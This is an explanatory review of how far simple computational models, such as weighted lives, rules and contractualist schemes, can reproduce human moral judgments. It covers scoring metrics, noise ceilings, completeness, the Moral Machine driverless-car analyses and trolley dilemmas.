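# How much of human moral judgment data simple computational models can explain

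## What counts as explaining moral judgment data?

Moral psychology studies how people decide what is right, wrong or permissible. Much of its evidence is *moral judgment data*, the recorded answers people give to questions about described situations, such as which of two groups a car should spare, whether someone may skip a queue, or whether it was wrong to break a promise. Several researchers have tried to reproduce these answers with *compact models*, which are formulas with few adjustable numbers and with terms a person can interpret, such as a weight for each life or a penalty for breaking a rule. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) sets out the wider programme of describing human moral judgment in computational terms and using the result to engineer ethical AI systems.

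If a compact model reproduced nearly all of people's moral judgments, much of ordinary morality could be described briefly. Studies report many percentages that seem relevant to whether such a model exists, but these can't be compared directly. The same flawless model can predict 70% of the answers in a data set and explain 16% of the variance in those answers and 95% of the variance in their averages.

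### Three kinds of data

The largest data sets consist of forced choices between groups of victims. In the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars, visitors made roughly forty million decisions about which of two groups a car should kill. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, modelled the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. A short list of features (who stands where, who is crossing legally, whether the car must swerve) describes each dilemma completely. The answers cover millions of different dilemmas, though some drew hundreds or thousands of responses.

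Laboratory studies more often use vignettes, short stories that end with a question about how acceptable an act is. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes one from the work on universalization, in which someone could start fishing in a lake with a new kind of hook. If enough other people adopt the hook, the fish population collapses. Because experimenters write the stories, they can change one detail at a time. They usually use a modest number of stories and collect a good number of answers to each.

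The third kind is everyday acts described in plain text. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) collected 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 11 million comments, or about thirty per post. No researcher designed these cases, and a model has to extract their features from the text before it can weigh them, which adds a source of error that the driverless-car data do not have.

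### Four families of model

*Utilitarian models* score each option by adding up the weighted outcomes for everyone affected, and predict that people will favour the option with the higher total. In the driverless-car version, each type of victim has a weight, and a group's value is the sum of its members' weights.

*Rule-based models*, which psychologists often call deontological, score options by whether they break or satisfy stated principles, regardless of the outcome. Each principle has a strength, so a rule against swerving can outweigh a rule against protecting people who cross illegally, or the reverse.

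*Contractualist models* predict approval when the affected parties would agree to the act, or to a rule that permits it. Two common versions are *virtual bargaining*, which simulates the deal those parties would make if they could talk, and *universalization*, which judges an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it.

*Resource-rational models* assume that people make the best use of limited time, information and computation, and so switch between ways of judging that need more or less of these resources. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) treats rules and the weighing of outcomes as ways to approximate an ideal agreement with fewer resources. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) models the choice of method as maximising expected mutual benefit minus a penalty for the resources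 the method uses.

### What each score rewards

All of these models predict a number for each case, usually the probability that a person will approve or the average rating people will give. Researchers can compare these predictions with people's answers in several ways.

*Accuracy* is the share of individual answers in which the person picked the option the model rated more likely. It doesn't measure how much more likely the model rated that option, so when the person says yes, a 51% prediction of yes counts the same as a 99% prediction.

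*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases by approval. It is the probability that the model gave a higher score to the case judged in a randomly drawn approving answer than to the case judged in a randomly drawn disapproving one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because only the order matters, a model that put every case between 90% and 95% approval could still have an excellent AUC.

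*Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and rewards predictions that rise and fall in step with the answers along a straight line. A model whose predictions are all twenty points too high can have a correlation of 1. *Explained variance*, or R², is less forgiving, since it compares the model's squared errors with those of someone who always predicts the overall mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the model}}{\text{variance of the answers}}$$

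R² depends on how closely a model's predictions match the actual levels of the judgments, and large misses lower it disproportionately. If the predictions have no systematic offset or stretch, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 describes the same fit as 49% of the variance explained, even though it sounds much better.

*Likelihood* is the probability that the model assigned to the answers people gave. It rewards confident predictions that turn out to be right. Analysts normally add up the logarithms of the probabilities for each answer. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) explains why the negative of that sum is also the length of the shortest message that could transmit the answers to someone who already had the model. A 50% prediction takes one bit per yes-or-no answer. An answer to which the model gave a 1% chance takes 6.6 bits, so a few confident wrong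 predictions can ruin a good score.

The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) starts from the likelihood and adds a charge for complexity. With k adjustable numbers and a maximised likelihood L,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

and lower is better. The idea is to reward fit that a model did not buy with extra parameters. In the data sets at issue here the charge often does very little. Take fifteen million answers and a model that improves the log-likelihood by a mere thousandth of a unit per answer: that lowers the AIC by about 30,000, and three thousand additional parameters raise it by only 6,000. Agrawal and colleagues saw exactly this when a neural network with more than three thousand parameters beat their 22-parameter model on AIC, and they concluded that on data of this size the criterion reduces to a measure of likelihood.

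The number of parameters is a crude measure of a model's flexibility in small studies too. Cueva simulated data from two theories of risk-taking, each with two free parameters. The data were the sure sums of money that people following each theory would consider as good as each of 50 gambles, with some noise added. When the less flexible theory had produced the data, AIC selected it only 48% of the time, because the other theory was flexible enough to fit the noise. A criterion that penalizes a model for the range of data sets it could have fitted, rather than for its number of parameters, chose correctly in 99% of the simulations.

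### One perfect model, several percentages

Suppose a survey contains many cases. In half of them 70% of people approve, in the other half 30% do, and people answer independently of one another. A model that predicts these rates exactly captures everything there is to learn about the cases.

The model predicts "approve" for the popular half and "disapprove" for the unpopular half. In each half, three in ten people give the opposite answer, so its accuracy on single answers is 70%. Its AUC is also 0.70.

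To calculate explained variance, we can code approval as 1 and disapproval as 0. Half of all answers are approvals, so single answers have a variance of 0.25. The true approval rate is either 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the case, and these rates have a variance of 0.04. The model captures all of that variance but none of the remaining 0.21, which comes from people disagreeing about the same case. It therefore explains 0.04 of 0.25, or 16%.

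If 100 people answer each case and we grade the same predictions against the average answer for each case, the variance between cases stays at 0.04, but the variance within cases, 0.21, is divided by 100. The model then explains 0.04 of a total variance of 0.0421, or about 95%. With ten people per case, it would explain 66%.

The gap between 16% and 95% therefore comes from the unit (a single answer or an average per case) and from how many answers went into each average, not from the model. A model that scores 95% on averages may be no better than one that scores 16% on single answers. Interpreting a percentage in this literature requires knowing its unit and the highest possible score.

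### Estimating the noise ceiling

The *noise ceiling* is the highest score any model could get, given that people disagree and sometimes contradict themselves. In the invented survey, the ceiling was obvious because we were given the true rates. In a real survey, researchers have to estimate it from the answers, which requires more than one answer to the same case.

The usual method splits the respondents to each case into two random halves, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across cases. If the halves agree closely, the averages carry mostly signal. Each half contains only half of the people, so its averages are noisier than those of the full sample, and a formula named after Spearman and Brown corrects for this. If r is the reliability of a single answer (the expected correlation between two people's answers across cases), then, as *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of ratings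 of meaning, states it, the reliability of an average over n people is

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

In the invented survey, r is 0.16, and n = 100 again gives 0.95. A researcher who did not know the rates could split the sample into two halves of fifty people and would find that they correlate at about 0.905. Correcting for the doubled sample size gives 2 × 0.905 / 1.905, or about 0.95.

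That figure is a ceiling on explained variance. The ceiling on the correlation is its square root, about 0.97. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, point to earlier work showing that researchers often confuse the two. The mistake is small for averages over a hundred people but large for single answers. The perfect model correlates at 0.40 with single answers, so anyone who took the reliability of 0.16 for the maximum correlation would conclude that the model had reached 2.5 times the ceiling. Maier and colleagues also find that existing estimators underestimate the ceiling for brain recordings in various settings. If the same holds for moral surveys, some models that seem to have reached the ceiling still miss some of the structure in the data.

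What counts as noise depends on what information the model has. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* estimated a ceiling from how inconsistently participants labelled the same faces, and attributed the part above the ceiling to factors other than the facial movements in its models. The same applies to moral judgments. An approval rate of 70% could mean that seven people in ten always approve, or that each person approves on seven occasions out of ten. A model given only the case has the same ceiling in both situations. A model also given each respondent's identity could in principle predict every answer in the first situation, but would do no better in the second. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking the same people again, but not by pooling one answer from each of many people. Measurements of how stable moral answers are do exist.

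### Completeness

A ceiling is half of what one needs, since a score also has a floor. Someone who guesses at random between two options is right half the time without any theory. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, combine floor and ceiling in one number, the fraction of the predictable variation that a model captures. With E for the expected prediction error,

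$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

The naive error is the error of a deliberately simple rule, such as guessing uniformly. The best error is the lowest that any rule could reach with the same information about each case. The economists estimate it with a lookup table that predicts, for each distinct case, the average (or the most common) answer that other people gave to that case. They measure the table's error on answers that were not used to build it.

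The 2019 working paper *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* uses examples from economics to show how far raw error can mislead. One task was to predict the last of eight coin flips that people had made up while trying to look random. Always predicting a 50% chance of heads gives a squared error of 0.25, and the best psychological model reduced that to 0.2492. This small reduction was 14% of the possible improvement, because the lookup table reached only 0.2441. For the prices that people put on gambles, a well-known four-parameter theory had a much larger squared error of 67.38. The naive error was 103.81 and the table's was 65.58, so the theory was 95% complete.

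Completeness still depends on how error is measured, as the invented survey can show. We can add a rougher model that sorts a quarter of the cases into the wrong half. It allows for these mistakes by predicting 60% approval for the cases it classifies as popular and 40% for the others.

| Score | Perfect model | Rough model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answers | 70% | 60% |
| AUC, single answers | 0.70 | 0.60 |
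| Correlation, single answers | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Explained variance, single answers | 16% | 4% |
| Explained variance, averages of 100 people | 95% | 24% |
| Completeness, counting wrong predictions | 100% | 50% |
| Completeness, using squared error | 100% | 25% |

Whether the rough model has done half or a quarter of the explaining is a matter of convention. The completeness rows give the perfect model 100% under either convention, which none of the other rows can do.

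The lookup table needs many answers per case to predict well. When Fudenberg and colleagues cut their coin-flip data to a tenth, the table's error rose to 0.2592, worse than always predicting 50%, because its rows had too few entries. Testing a table on the answers used to build it makes judgments look more predictable than they are. For example, a dilemma that only one person answered looks perfectly predictable. Agrawal and colleagues computed their upper bound for the driverless-car data this way, and they note that it was the only figure in their comparison not tested on fresh answers. The true upper bound is probably lower, and the best models are probably closer to it than the published gap suggests.

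A model can also achieve high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of answers, including patterns that no human population would produce. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with *restrictiveness*, a measure of how badly the model fits made-up data. A model that is both complete and restrictive fits real data well and made-up data badly. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) makes the related criticism that the standard measure scores a theory only at its best-fitting parameter values, so specifying the parameters in advance doesn't improve the theory's score. This matters for compact models of morality because most of them get their weights by fitting the same kind of data they then predict.

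### Cases built to separate theories

Even with its unit, floor and ceiling stated, a percentage belongs to a particular set of cases, and somebody chose that set.

Experimenters have a good reason to choose cases on which theories disagree. If a utilitarian model and a rule-based model both predict approval, an answer of "acceptable" supports them equally. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* uses stories chosen because the rival models make different predictions about them. This is the right way to find out whether people ever reason in a certain way, but it cannot show how often they do. It measures a theory's accuracy only on cases where the theories disagree, and the experimenter chooses how many of those to include, so their frequency need not match daily life. It also leaves out every situation in which the judgment depends on something neither theory mentions.

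Economists' data on games show how much a researcher's choice of games can change a model's completeness. One model assumes that people playing an unfamiliar game reason a limited number of steps about their opponents. It was 68% complete on games where no move was plainly inferior to another, but Fudenberg and colleagues found it 97% complete on games where the simplest line of reasoning pointed strongly to one move.

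Moral psychology has drawn its data from a narrow selection of cases. According to *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, the overwhelming majority of studies of moral dilemmas use trolley-type dilemmas, in which one person must die for several others to live. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, describes how later studies kept only the dilemmas that divided participants. They dropped the case of killing one person to give his organs to five others as "low conflict" because almost everyone rejects the killing, even though the case contrasts deontology and utilitarianism about as clearly as a story can. This removed answers that a rule against killing would have predicted easily and that a simple count of lives would have gotten nearly all wrong.

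Kahane's deeper objection is that a successful fit does not show that people are making utilitarian judgments. A person who approves of sacrificing one to save five has given weight to numbers, which ordinary morality also does. Utilitarianism goes much further, requiring people to maximize total welfare and count strangers as much as their own children. Kahane cites evidence that willingness to set aside the rule against harming in these dilemmas does not correlate with willingness to set aside other rules, such as the one against lying. A model based on a weighted sum of lives can therefore fit trolley answers well but predict the same people's judgments about lying poorly.

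The Reddit posts give some idea of the dilemmas such a model would have to handle outside the laboratory. Yudkin and colleagues sorted the posts into 29 types of dilemma, and a post could belong to several. The most frequent type, in 44.2% of posts, was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Failing to do something the other person expected came up in 24.0%, and broken promises in 9.0%. A formula whose only terms are lives lost and cars swerving covers almost none of this. The posts aren't a representative sample of life either, because the forum's users are young and post about acts they are unsure of. The posts therefore include few acts that are plainly fine or plainly terrible, which almost any model would judge well.

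## How well do weighted lives and a few rules predict driverless-car dilemmas?

The Moral Machine is the largest test of compact models so far, and probably one of the easiest. It also has enough answers for researchers to estimate roughly how much any model could predict.

### The survey and its visitors

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions made by visitors from 233 countries and territories on a website that opened in June 2016. In every dilemma, a driverless car's brakes have failed. If the car stays in its lane, it kills one group of up to five characters, and if it swerves, it kills another. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The twenty possible characters include a man, a girl, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, doctors, executives, athletes, a dog and a cat.

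Visitors answered thirteen dilemmas per session. The website's software generated two dilemmas for each of six contrasts: people against pets, the young against the old, women against men, the fit against the large, high against low social status, and a group against the same group with extra members. It generated the thirteenth at random. The software also varied which group stood in the car's path, whether both groups were pedestrians or one was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

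Because these details were random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the average effect of each factor by comparing how often visitors spared each kind of group. Visitors spared the younger group 49 percentage points more often than the older one, a split of about 75 to 25, since one of the two groups always dies. They also strongly favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. They had weaker preferences for women, athletes and executives. The preference for letting the car stay in its lane was only 6 points, or about 53 to 47. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far they are from these averages.

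The respondents volunteered, and most were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the census on age, sex, income and education, only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. This suggests that the skewed sample had little effect on the other preferences, provided that people who played the game think like demographically similar people who didn't, which nobody has checked. The strength of the preferences also varied by region. Visitors from a cluster of mainly East Asian and Islamic countries favoured the young less strongly, and those from Latin America and countries with French influence favoured people over pets less strongly.

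### Weighing lives and rules

Average effects don't show what people choose when their preferences conflict, for example when the car must hit either an old doctor crossing legally or a boy crossing illegally. Predicting such choices requires a model that weighs the considerations against each other. Agrawal and colleagues fitted several such models to the fifteen million decisions in which the car was empty and only pedestrians were at risk.

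Their utilitarian model gives each group a value by adding up the weights of its members:

$$v = \sum_i u_i l_i$$

Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ in the group and $u_i$ is the weight of that type, so there are twenty weights to estimate. The name applies only loosely, since the weights can take whatever values fit the answers best and needn't count everyone equally.

Their rule-based model ignores who the victims are. It has two principles, each with a strength $\lambda_m$ and an indicator $f_m$ that is 1 if the principle applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't:

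$$v = \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

One principle penalises a group if saving it requires the car to swerve. The other penalises a group that is crossing illegally, on the theory that people who break the law give up some of their claim to its protection. The hybrid model adds the two sums together and has 22 parameters:

$$v = \sum_i u_i l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

To turn values into predictions, all three models use the *softmax* rule, under which the probability of saving the group on the left is

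$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}} + e^{v_{\text{right}}}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two values. Equal values give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In one of the fitted models, a girl has a weight of 1.29 and an old man 0.26, so if nothing else distinguished the two sides, the model would predict that 74% of people save the girl.

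The hybrid model makes strong assumptions, including that all respondents share the same weights and that a character's weight doesn't depend on who else is in the group or on the other side. Researchers have also fitted models person by person, which can help show how much of the remaining error comes from disagreement between people.

For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network without these assumptions. Its 42 inputs were the number of each type of character on each side, the car's lane and the crossing signal. The hybrid model uses the same information, but the network could combine it in any way that its three layers of 32 units allowed.

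### The scores

The researchers fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. They held out whole dilemmas so that a model could not do well by memorising how people had answered a particular one. The table also shows two versions of completeness, both measured from the 50% that guessing achieves. One uses the lookup table as the ceiling, and the other uses the neural network.

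| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | AUC | Completeness (lookup table as ceiling) | Completeness (network as ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 2 | 63.0% | 0.631 | 43% | 49% |
| Weighted lives | 20 | 71.9% | 0.779 | 72% | 82% |
| Hybrid | 22 | 75.6% | 0.814 | 84% | 96% |
| Hybrid plus six contrasts | 28 | 76.0% | 0.823 | 86% | 97% |
| Final interpretable model | 211 | 76.8% | 0.830 | 88% | 100% |
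| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% | 0.833 | 88% | 100% |
| Lookup table | one entry per dilemma | 80.4% | 0.890 | 100% | – |

The model with twenty-two parameters comes within 1.2 percentage points of the accuracy of a neural network with more than three thousand. Most of that accuracy comes from weighting lives, and in particular from weighting them unequally. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier analysis of 12.5 million of the decisions, also tested a model that gives every character the same weight. It predicted 57.1% of decisions correctly. A model with one weight for all humans and another for all animals got 63.0%, and one with twenty separate weights got 73.2%. Much of the equal-weight model's low accuracy is due to the survey's design. Five of the six contrasts put the same number of characters on each side, so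 equal weights favor neither group in ten of every thirteen dilemmas.

How complete the final model is depends heavily on which ceiling one accepts. The lookup table's score is too high, because Agrawal and colleagues tested the table on the same answers they had used to build it. They had little choice given how they split the data, since a table has no entries for dilemmas that were not in the data used to build it.

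The survey's design allows a rough estimate of how much this inflates the ceiling. The fully random dilemmas are drawn from about 14 billion possible line-ups, so most of those that visitors saw will have received only one answer, which the table repeats. These dilemmas account for one answer in thirteen. If the network's 77% is about the best that a model can do on them, the table's automatic 100% raises its overall accuracy by 23/13, or about 1.8 points, which is half of the 3.6-point gap between the table and the network. The dilemmas that set more characters against fewer account for another two answers in thirteen. Among pedestrians, that is about 2.3 million answers spread over some seven million possible dilemmas. Small line-ups came up often, but many of the larger ones must also have had only one or two answers, so the inflation could easily account for the whole gap.

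The true ceiling is at least about 76.8%, because the network reached that on new dilemmas. So the final interpretable model captures between 88% and 100% of what the facts of the dilemma can predict about people's answers, and the upper end seems more likely.

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) supports this with a newer network, a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. It was trained on answers from visitors who had also filled in the website's questionnaire. With 104,000 parameters, it got 77.1% of held-out dilemmas right, and the best variant they tried got 77.5%. The two studies used different subsets, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean nothing, but using about thirty times as many parameters clearly did not make people's answers much more predictable. Most of what the transformer had learned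 was a weighted sum. When Goel and colleagues extracted one weight per character from the trained network and added these up for each dilemma, the sums favoured the same side as the network in 92% of test dilemmas, compared with 78% for always naming the more common side.

### Looking for the predictable errors

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to identify and describe the hybrid model's remaining systematic mistakes. The traditional method is to list the cases with the largest residuals, look for a pattern, and add a term to the model that captures it. They argue that this works badly on very large data sets.

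Suppose the true approval rate for a dilemma $x$ is $f(x)$, the observed rate is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the model predicts $g(x)$. The expected squared residual is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

The first term on the right is the model's real error and the second is noise. The noise might be modest on average, but a researcher reads only the top of the list. As the number of dilemmas grows, the largest noise values grow too, and more of the dilemmas at the top are there by chance.

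Their alternative, *scientific regret minimization*, compares the model with the network's prediction $\hat f(x)$ instead of the data. The difference between the two predictions contains no noise from the answers to that particular dilemma. It does contain the network's own errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2 + 2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2\big]$$

The comparison is better than the traditional one when the last two terms sum to less than $\sigma^2$. More training data reduces the network's errors, so this condition will hold once the data set is large enough. Agrawal and colleagues checked the argument on artificial data from a known curve, and comparison with the network became the better method once the network's error fell below the noise. With real data nobody knows $f$, so they treated the network predicting better than the psychological model as a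 sign that they had enough data. In the earlier analysis, this happened at around 100,000 decisions.

The procedure has these steps:

1. Train a flexible network on the data, to learn which answers are predictable.
2. Fit an interpretable model to the same data.
3. List the dilemmas on which the two predictions differ most.
4. Look for what these dilemmas have in common, and express it as a new feature.
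5. Add the feature, refit the model, and repeat until the two models score about equally well.
6. Test the resulting hypotheses in new experiments.

The "regret" in the name refers to errors that a better model could have avoided. Nobody should regret failing to predict a coin flip.

The largest raw residual for the hybrid model illustrates the problem. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the four people. The hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues compared this result with the 44 other dilemmas of the same kind that had at least fifty responses. In all of them, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people, which suggests that the 99.4% figure reflects a problem with the data rather than a moral principle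 that favours cats.

They attribute the odd result to noise, but ordinary sampling noise can't explain it. If 649 people answered independently and 17% of them would kill the humans, chance would move the result by a point or two, whereas this one is off by more than eighty. The number of answers is also suspicious, because under the survey's sampling rules this exact line-up should have come up perhaps a dozen times. A script or a single visitor submitting the same answer over and over would produce both oddities. The list of large residuals from later in the process includes a dilemma on which all 1,124 answers agree, although the network predicted a split of 44 to 56. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which reuses the data set, screens out bots and keeps only respondents with between 100 and 500 answers. Even without such screening, the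 network's predictions are partly protected from these errors, because each one draws on the answers to thousands of similar dilemmas.

The raw residual sometimes exaggerates a real mistake by the model. In the dilemma with the second-largest residual, an old woman and a pregnant woman are crossing illegally in the car's path, and a dog and a cat are crossing legally in the other lane. The hybrid model predicted that 59.1% of respondents would kill the women. Only 5.1% did, but the network predicted 25.8%, and in twelve similar dilemmas the figure ranged from 14.7% to 35.8%.

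Scientific regret minimization cannot reveal an effect that both the network and the simple model fail to capture, because their predictions then agree and leave no residual. The middle term of the second equation describes this limitation. The method can therefore improve an interpretable model only up to the level of the network.

The 28-parameter model, built by studying a few dozen dilemmas, did slightly better than a more automatic approach. Agrawal and colleagues also started from the hybrid model's features, added two- and three-way combinations of them, and used a statistical procedure to discard those that made no clear difference. This cut 1,562 features to 181, and the resulting model got 75.8% right, compared with 76.0% for the 28-parameter model. A feature such as "this dilemma sets people against animals" depends on all twenty characters at once, so a search through combinations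 of up to three features could not have found it.

A person still does the reading and naming. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) used a language model for this step. Their target was to match the predictions of a second model, Centaur, which was trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. They used a task in which people judged which of two products was better from expert ratings. After five rounds of revision, simple models fit the data nearly as well as Centaur, and the best one fit slightly better. They have not tried the method on moral judgments.

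### The features and the follow-up experiments

In the 2019 analysis, the first mistakes found in the model with weights and two rules involved choices between people and pets. When a pregnant woman was crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat was crossing legally in the other lane, 77.9% of visitors saved the woman. The model predicted 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and for breaking the law together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. The network predicted 79.7%. Visitors seem to have treated "save people before animals" as a separate principle that largely overrode the traffic rules. They seem to have treated age similarly. When a man was in the car's path and a boy was in the other lane, 11.3% saved the man, while the model predicted 41.7%.

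A weighted sum gives each group a value that stays the same whichever group it is compared with. These terms, such as "people against animals", depend on both groups, so a model that includes them no longer gives each group a value independent of the other.

Later rounds added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of the contrasts with the car's lane and the crossing signal. Agrawal and colleagues registered predictions in advance for three of the resulting patterns and recruited 2,086 paid participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk to test them. Each participant judged 28 dilemmas.

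The first prediction was that criminals don't benefit from the rule that people come before animals. Participants chose whether to save a dog or a person, who was either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Depending on the lane and the signal, between 63% and 78% saved the criminal, and between 79% and 91% saved the others. Participants saved the criminal less often in all eighteen comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, and every difference was statistically significant.

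The direction of the effect replicated very well, but the share of people who saved the criminal did not. On the original website, visitors saved the criminal in only 37% to 56% of answers, and in three of the six situations most chose to save the dog. A clear majority of the paid participants saved the criminal in all six, so a model fitted to the website's answers would have predicted the wrong majority in those three.

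The second pattern concerned children who cross illegally. In any weighted sum, adding the same person to both sides leaves the difference between them unchanged. When a girl was crossing legally, visitors to the website chose similarly between her and an old woman whether or not a woman was added to each side. When the girl was crossing illegally in the car's path, 66% saved her if she was alone, but only 53% saved her side if a woman was added to each. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the rules but hold an accompanying adult responsible.

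The follow-up experiment doesn't clearly support the hypothesis. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none, but the differences in the published table are in the opposite direction to those predicted. For a boy crossing illegally in the car's path, the table lists 71% saving his side with an adult and 64% without, whereas the website's figures were 52% and 64%. Either two columns of the table were swapped or the experiment contradicts the hypothesis. Until someone reanalyses the data, the original survey is the only evidence for this pattern.

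The third pattern was that people gave more benefit of the doubt to those they generally preferred to save. Some dilemmas have no crossing signal, so nobody can tell whether the pedestrians are breaking the law. When the car was heading for the preferred person (the woman rather than the man, or the athlete rather than the large person), people treated the crossing as halfway between legal and illegal. When it was heading for the other person, they treated the crossing as almost illegal. With no signal, 14% of participants saved an adult man in the car's path, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal versions. For an adult woman the figures were 55% and 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

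The experiments therefore confirm at least two effects that the 22-parameter model cannot represent, but these effects add little to overall accuracy. Going from 22 parameters to 211 raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and made the weights much harder to interpret, because a character's weight no longer shows by itself how much visitors valued that character. In the final model a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog has a weight of 0.333, but visitors still preferred to save people over animals. A separate term worth 1.034 now represents that preference, and eight more terms adjust it for the lane and the signal.

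### How much the design contributes

The first six features that Agrawal and colleagues added were the six contrasts that the website's software had used to build its dilemmas. They say nobody had told the participants about these contrasts, and conclude that people had noticed them and taken them into account. That may be true of a visitor's first session. But after every thirteen dilemmas, the website showed visitors how much each of these factors had mattered in their decisions, so anyone who stayed for a second session had already been shown them.

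The contrasts also affect how important each consideration appears to be. If a dilemma sets three men against three women and nothing else differs, a visitor who considers sex irrelevant cannot say so, and any slight leaning decides the answer. Awad and colleagues considered what would happen if the survey gave equal space to dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men. They expected the measured effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species to fall by half, and those of swerving, legality and being a passenger to rise. The comparison between weighted lives and rules would also shift, because when both groups are alike, the sum of lives is equal on both sides and only the two rules can predict the choice. The scores of 71.9% and 63.0% apply to this mixture of dilemmas, and a different mixture could narrow the difference or reverse it.

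The models were also given the relevant features, but in a real situation someone has to notice that a pedestrian is a child, that the light is red and that these facts matter. The high completeness scores apply only to weighing the facts, which is the last step of moral judgment.

The survey also made weighing lives simpler than it usually is. Every character hit by the car was certain to die, and visitors knew exactly what kind of person each one was. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they made them to keep the project manageable. The data therefore contain no evidence about how people trade a small risk to many against a large risk to one, or how sure they need to be that someone is breaking the law before they hold it against them. The victims were all strangers to the respondents, who only ever answered one question, with two possible answers.

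*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a separate set of 24 weights to each of 137 countries and treats each country as a voter with those moral preferences. The weights are probably an adequate summary of how a country's visitors answered these dilemmas, given how well 22 weights did for the world as a whole. But they don't cover considerations that the survey never varied. For instance, no dilemma specified whether the car's designer had meant to cause a death, or whether one person's body was used to stop the car from hitting the others, so the fits contain no weight for intention or for using someone as a means.

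## What do models of harm, intention and norms achieve in trolley-type dilemmas?

Trolley dilemmas test intention and the use of someone as a means, the two considerations missing from the Moral Machine. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the man.

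A model that only counts outcomes can't reproduce both judgments. Each act kills one person to save five, so the model gives both acts the same score no matter how much weight it gives a life. Separate weights for children, doctors and criminals helped a great deal in modeling judgments about driverless cars, but they don't help here because the same six people could appear in both stories.

### Means and side effects

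Adding one term to the model, a penalty for harming someone as a means to an end, fixes this. The penalty applies on the footbridge, where the plan fails unless the trolley hits the man, but not at the switch, where the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. It resembles the penalty for swerving in the driverless-car models, but the survey's software recorded whether the car swerved, while here someone has to work out from the story whether the harm is a means.

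Philosophers call the underlying principle the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intending harm is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect. The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed that people apply such principles unconsciously, much as speakers apply rules of grammar. In his *moral grammar*, the mind first turns a story into a diagram of acts and effects and marks which are goals, means and side effects. It then applies rules like those of criminal law, including a ban on hitting people without their consent and an exception for harm that is the unavoidable side effect of a greater good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* calls this "linguistic analogy" perhaps the most influential research programme that combines innate and cultural factors.

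Pushing the man off the footbridge also involves bodily force and closeness to the victim, so that case does not test the principle alone. Mikhail used a better comparison, which is the starting point for *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015). In the loop version, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley will still reach the five unless it hits the man on the loop and stops. The bystander throws the same switch and the same number die, but people judge the act less permissible than on an ordinary side track.

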